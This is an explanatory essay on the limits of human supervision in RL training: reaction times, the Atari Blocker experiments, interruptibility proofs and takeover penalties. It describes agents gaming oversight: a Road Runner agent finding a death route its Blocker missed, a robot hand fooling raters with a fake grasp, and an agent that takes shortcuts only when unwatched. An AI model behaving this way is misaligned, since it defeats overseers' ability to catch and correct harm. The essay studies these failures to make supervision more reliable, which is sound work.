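People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to something an agent does. In that time, an object moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 0.3 to 1.2 metres, and it still has to slow down. When a robot arm is 10 centimetres from something fragile, a trainer who needs 0.8 seconds to respond can prevent contact only if the arm is approaching at less than 12.5 centimetres a second, even assuming it can stop instantly.

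These figures assume that the trainer is looking at the right spot and recognises the danger immediately. In the GAINS study, two operators marked failure videos. Zhang and colleagues report that, for one of them, the timing of 39 per cent of interventions varied by 20 to 50 frames, or about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds. At 1.5 metres a second, an agent travels 1 to 2.5 metres in that time. From the second viewing on, the operators knew how each video ended, whereas a trainer watching live does not know what will happen and may wait an hour for one dangerous moment.

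Long sessions may make this worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give fatigue, inconsistent response times and labour costs as reasons for developing AutoSERL, their system of automatic corrections. They didn't measure fatigue, so their work doesn't show how quickly a trainer's attention fades.

### Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

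Reaction time matters less if a person can check each action before it takes effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this in three Atari games:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the game runs slowly enough for a person to check it. The person lets the action through or replaces it with a safe one. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action.
2. After 4.5 hours, the program trains a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. The designers set its threshold low, so that it would rather block a harmless action than miss a dangerous one.
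3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Two members of the research team did the watching. Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so the team chose an event in each game to treat as a catastrophe:

| Game | Forbidden event | Result with the person and then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
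| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The method prevented many forbidden events, since agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. It worked best where the rule was simple. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent the team had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

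Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from dying. A death at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling through the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen too few examples of that position to recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

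The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples. The retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, but one death per 10,000 frames remained. An agent that explores for millions of steps will try many situations that the Blocker has never seen, and if the Blocker wrongly allows an action that earns points, the reward encourages the agent to repeat it.

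All the forbidden events were also ones a person could prevent at the last moment, but many harms can't be stopped that late. In Pong, for example, an agent may make the mistake that loses the point hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, and someone who steps in just before it does can't save the point.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

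time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, and labelled 120 catastrophes in total. That comes to about 4.4 hours of the person's time, close to the reported four hours.

As the agent gets safer, a person has to watch longer to collect examples of dangerous actions. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 contained an attempt to enter it. If the agent had been that careful from the start, a person would have had to watch continuously for about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe would be a fall from a ledge, the team estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year, because agents might need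 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

Later systems have reduced this labour mainly by learning from less experience. HIL-SERL trained robots in one to six hours per task, so a person could watch the whole session and didn't need to train a replacement. Saunders and colleagues had called for agents that learn faster, but warned that such agents soon stop making the mistakes a Blocker could learn from.

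Other work has improved how a system responds after it detects danger. The Blocker either substituted an action the person had chosen in advance or made the agent choose again. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. That policy can respond differently in each situation, which is useful for a car that should sometimes brake and sometimes steer.

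AutoSERL corrects the robot without a person. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of a demonstrated path, the program usually guides it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Because the demonstrator avoided obstacles, the path avoids those that were there during the demonstration, but it doesn't protect a hand that someone puts in the way later.

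### What the agent learned from being blocked

The Pong experiment also shows that a safe training session doesn't guarantee a safe agent. Saunders and colleagues heavily penalized another agent for entering the forbidden zone, but stopped blocking it from entering after the first phase. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, yet the agent never completely stopped entering the zone.

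To find out why, they counted how often a trained agent still tried to enter the zone while the Blocker was preventing it:

| Action choice | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choices can't be the main cause, because the attempts continued when the team removed the randomness but let the agent keep learning. The likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it learned earlier as it learns from new experience. Once the agent avoided the zone, it stopped receiving the penalties that would have reinforced staying away. Even after it had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

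Without the Blocker, the agent that was still learning would have entered the zone about once every 80 episodes. An agent that keeps learning after the trainer leaves may stop avoiding dangers it avoided when the trainer last checked it. A developer could therefore keep the Blocker in place, or stop the learning and test the agent in its final state.

### Approval covers only what the trainer saw and understood

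A trainer can also approve of behaviour that only looks right. In one experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that adding thick white lines to the scene solved this particular problem by helping people judge depth.

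People preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and the reward model learned to predict this preference. From the camera's angle, a hand in front of the object looked like a real grasp, so the hand could earn the same reward for either, without any intention to deceive.

In the same line of research, Christiano and colleagues told people comparing clips of simulated walking robots to judge only events they actually saw. The rule is sensible because guesses would make the answers less consistent, but it also means that a preference contains no reliable information about anything outside the picture. A trainer at the controls might discover the false grasp by lifting the hand and seeing the object stay behind, while someone scoring from the same screen couldn't test the grasp that way.

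Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way* and blame the single camera view. They collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, including recent large models, which shows that such surprises are not confined to one method. They selected striking cases, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises occur.

A better view doesn't help if the trainer can't interpret what they see. They may clearly see a robot push a plug into a socket without knowing that the angle will damage the contacts. Language-model users have the same problem when they approve an answer they can't check.

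The trainer's presence may affect what the agent learns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, treats the "absent supervisor" as a separate safety problem. Suppose a robot's camera shows whether the trainer is in the room, and the robot sometimes practises alone. If only the trainer penalises a risky shortcut, the robot earns the most reward by avoiding the shortcut when the trainer is visible and taking it otherwise. If the trainer is always present during training, the data contain no evidence about what the robot will do alone.

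### How interruptions can distort learning

Stopping an agent can teach it the wrong lesson even when the stop was justified. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip is a single choice, going outside earns 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still considers carrying more important.

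They want the agent to learn the task as if nobody would interrupt it again. In their definition, an interruption replaces the agent's own policy π with another, such as "stop" or "step back from the edge". When someone requests an interruption at step t, the agent obeys with a probability of at most θₜ, which rises towards 1. The policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any replacement policy, there is a schedule for θₜ under which

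V(best policy) − V(π) → 0

Both values are the returns expected if there are no further interruptions, starting from the situations the interrupted agent has reached. Interruptions may therefore change what the agent does during training, but their effect on its own choices has to disappear in the long run.

Q-learning meets this definition under certain conditions, while Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not. They move the value of an action towards different targets:

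- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

Suppose stepping outside earns nothing by itself, the trip ends after the next action, and γ is 0.9. If that next action is carrying a box, it earns 1. If it is the interruption policy's action, returning empty-handed, it earns 0. Q-learning uses the higher reward, so it values stepping outside at 0.9, more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, so if a person interrupts half the trips, it values stepping outside at 0.45 and the robot stays inside.

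Orseau and Armstrong correct this by changing Sarsa's target to use an a′ drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forced a different action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods have the same weakness as standard Sarsa, though a simple change can sometimes remove it. HIL-SERL's target works like the corrected Sarsa's, so a takeover doesn't directly lower the value of the step before it. However, the proof is for a finite table of values, not a neural network, and long rescues can still distort a network's estimates.

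The proof for Q-learning also assumes that:

- the reward function is correct
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often
- the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace
- the agent can get from any state to any other.

The last assumption rules out permanent damage. A robot that has broken its arm or injured someone can't return to the state before the accident, so the guarantee doesn't cover the accidents that matter most. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for environments where mistakes can be permanent, but it applies to an idealised agent in a deterministic world.

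The schedule for θₜ is another practical problem, because the agent sometimes ignores the stop button when θₜ is below 1. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) objects that the method works only if this new parameter changes slowly enough. One schedule in the proof is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of requests after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps a second. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows learning about what lies beyond the interruption. For a real emergency stop, the designer should give up the guarantee and make the button work every time.

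### When the agent's goal is to avoid takeovers

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from influencing what the agent learns to prefer. RLIF does the opposite by penalising the agent for causing a takeover. The penalty teaches good behaviour only if trainers step in whenever behaviour is bad.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for inserting a plug and loses 1 if the trainer takes over. A careful method succeeds 80 per cent of the time and never causes a takeover, so it earns 0.8 on average. A rough method always succeeds if left alone but bends a pin inside the socket. If the trainer notices and intervenes with probability p, the rough method earns 1 − 2p on average. This is more than the careful method earns when p is below 0.1, so a trainer who misses 19 of 20 bent pins would reinforce the rough method.

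The stops may also protect against only some dangers. In their spacecraft simulations, Pronovost and colleagues tried stops that depended only on horizontal movement. With these stops, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which the stops did nothing to prevent.

A falling intervention rate may therefore mean that the robot has improved or that the trainer has stopped noticing its mistakes. A low number of accidents also does not show that the robot is doing its job. When Zhang and colleagues removed GAINS's adjustment for learning from large success rewards, the simulated robot broke fewer safety limits but completed the task less often because it had become too cautious.

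### Making human supervision more reliable

The strongest reply to these objections is that an imperfect trainer still prevents accidents. A trainer who catches nine in ten dangerous movements reduces ten accidents to one. The Atari results support this: a few hours of human attention, extended by a Blocker, eliminated the forbidden events in two games and greatly reduced them in the third. The remaining risk depends on what protects people and equipment when the trainer misses something.

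Speed limits give the trainer more time to intervene. At 0.25 metres a second, an arm travels 20 centimetres during a 0.8-second delay, compared with 1.2 metres at 1.5 metres a second. Force limits, such as those in HIL-SERL's controller, reduce the damage from contact that the trainer doesn't prevent.

A separate safety stop should work whatever the policy or the trainer does. GAINS's simulations end an attempt if the robot leaves its workspace, moves too fast or hits itself. Unlike a learned policy, fixed rules like these aren't subject to forgetting, but they cover only the dangers the designer anticipated. If a trainer misses one dangerous movement in 10, an automatic stop misses one in 100, and their errors are independent, then one dangerous movement in 1,000 gets past both. If both rely on the same camera, one blocked view could make them fail at the same time.

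Developers also need to test the agent without help. Zhang and colleagues counted any real-robot attempt with human intervention as a failure. Liu and colleagues switched off AutoSERL's automatic corrections for testing, and their robot succeeded in all 50 attempts at each of five tasks, including inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. The true failure rate for each task could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and the tests did not vary the starting positions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent causes harm in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 harmless attempts in a row, under conditions like those of real use.

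Recordings let people look for mistakes without having to react in time. Videos of Road Runner revealed the trick in the corner, though only after the deaths. Reviewers can slow a recording down, replay it and ask a specialist about it, but they can't recover what the camera missed. For the robot hand, a second camera angle would have exposed the false grasp, and on a physical robot a force sensor could show whether the hand was carrying any weight.
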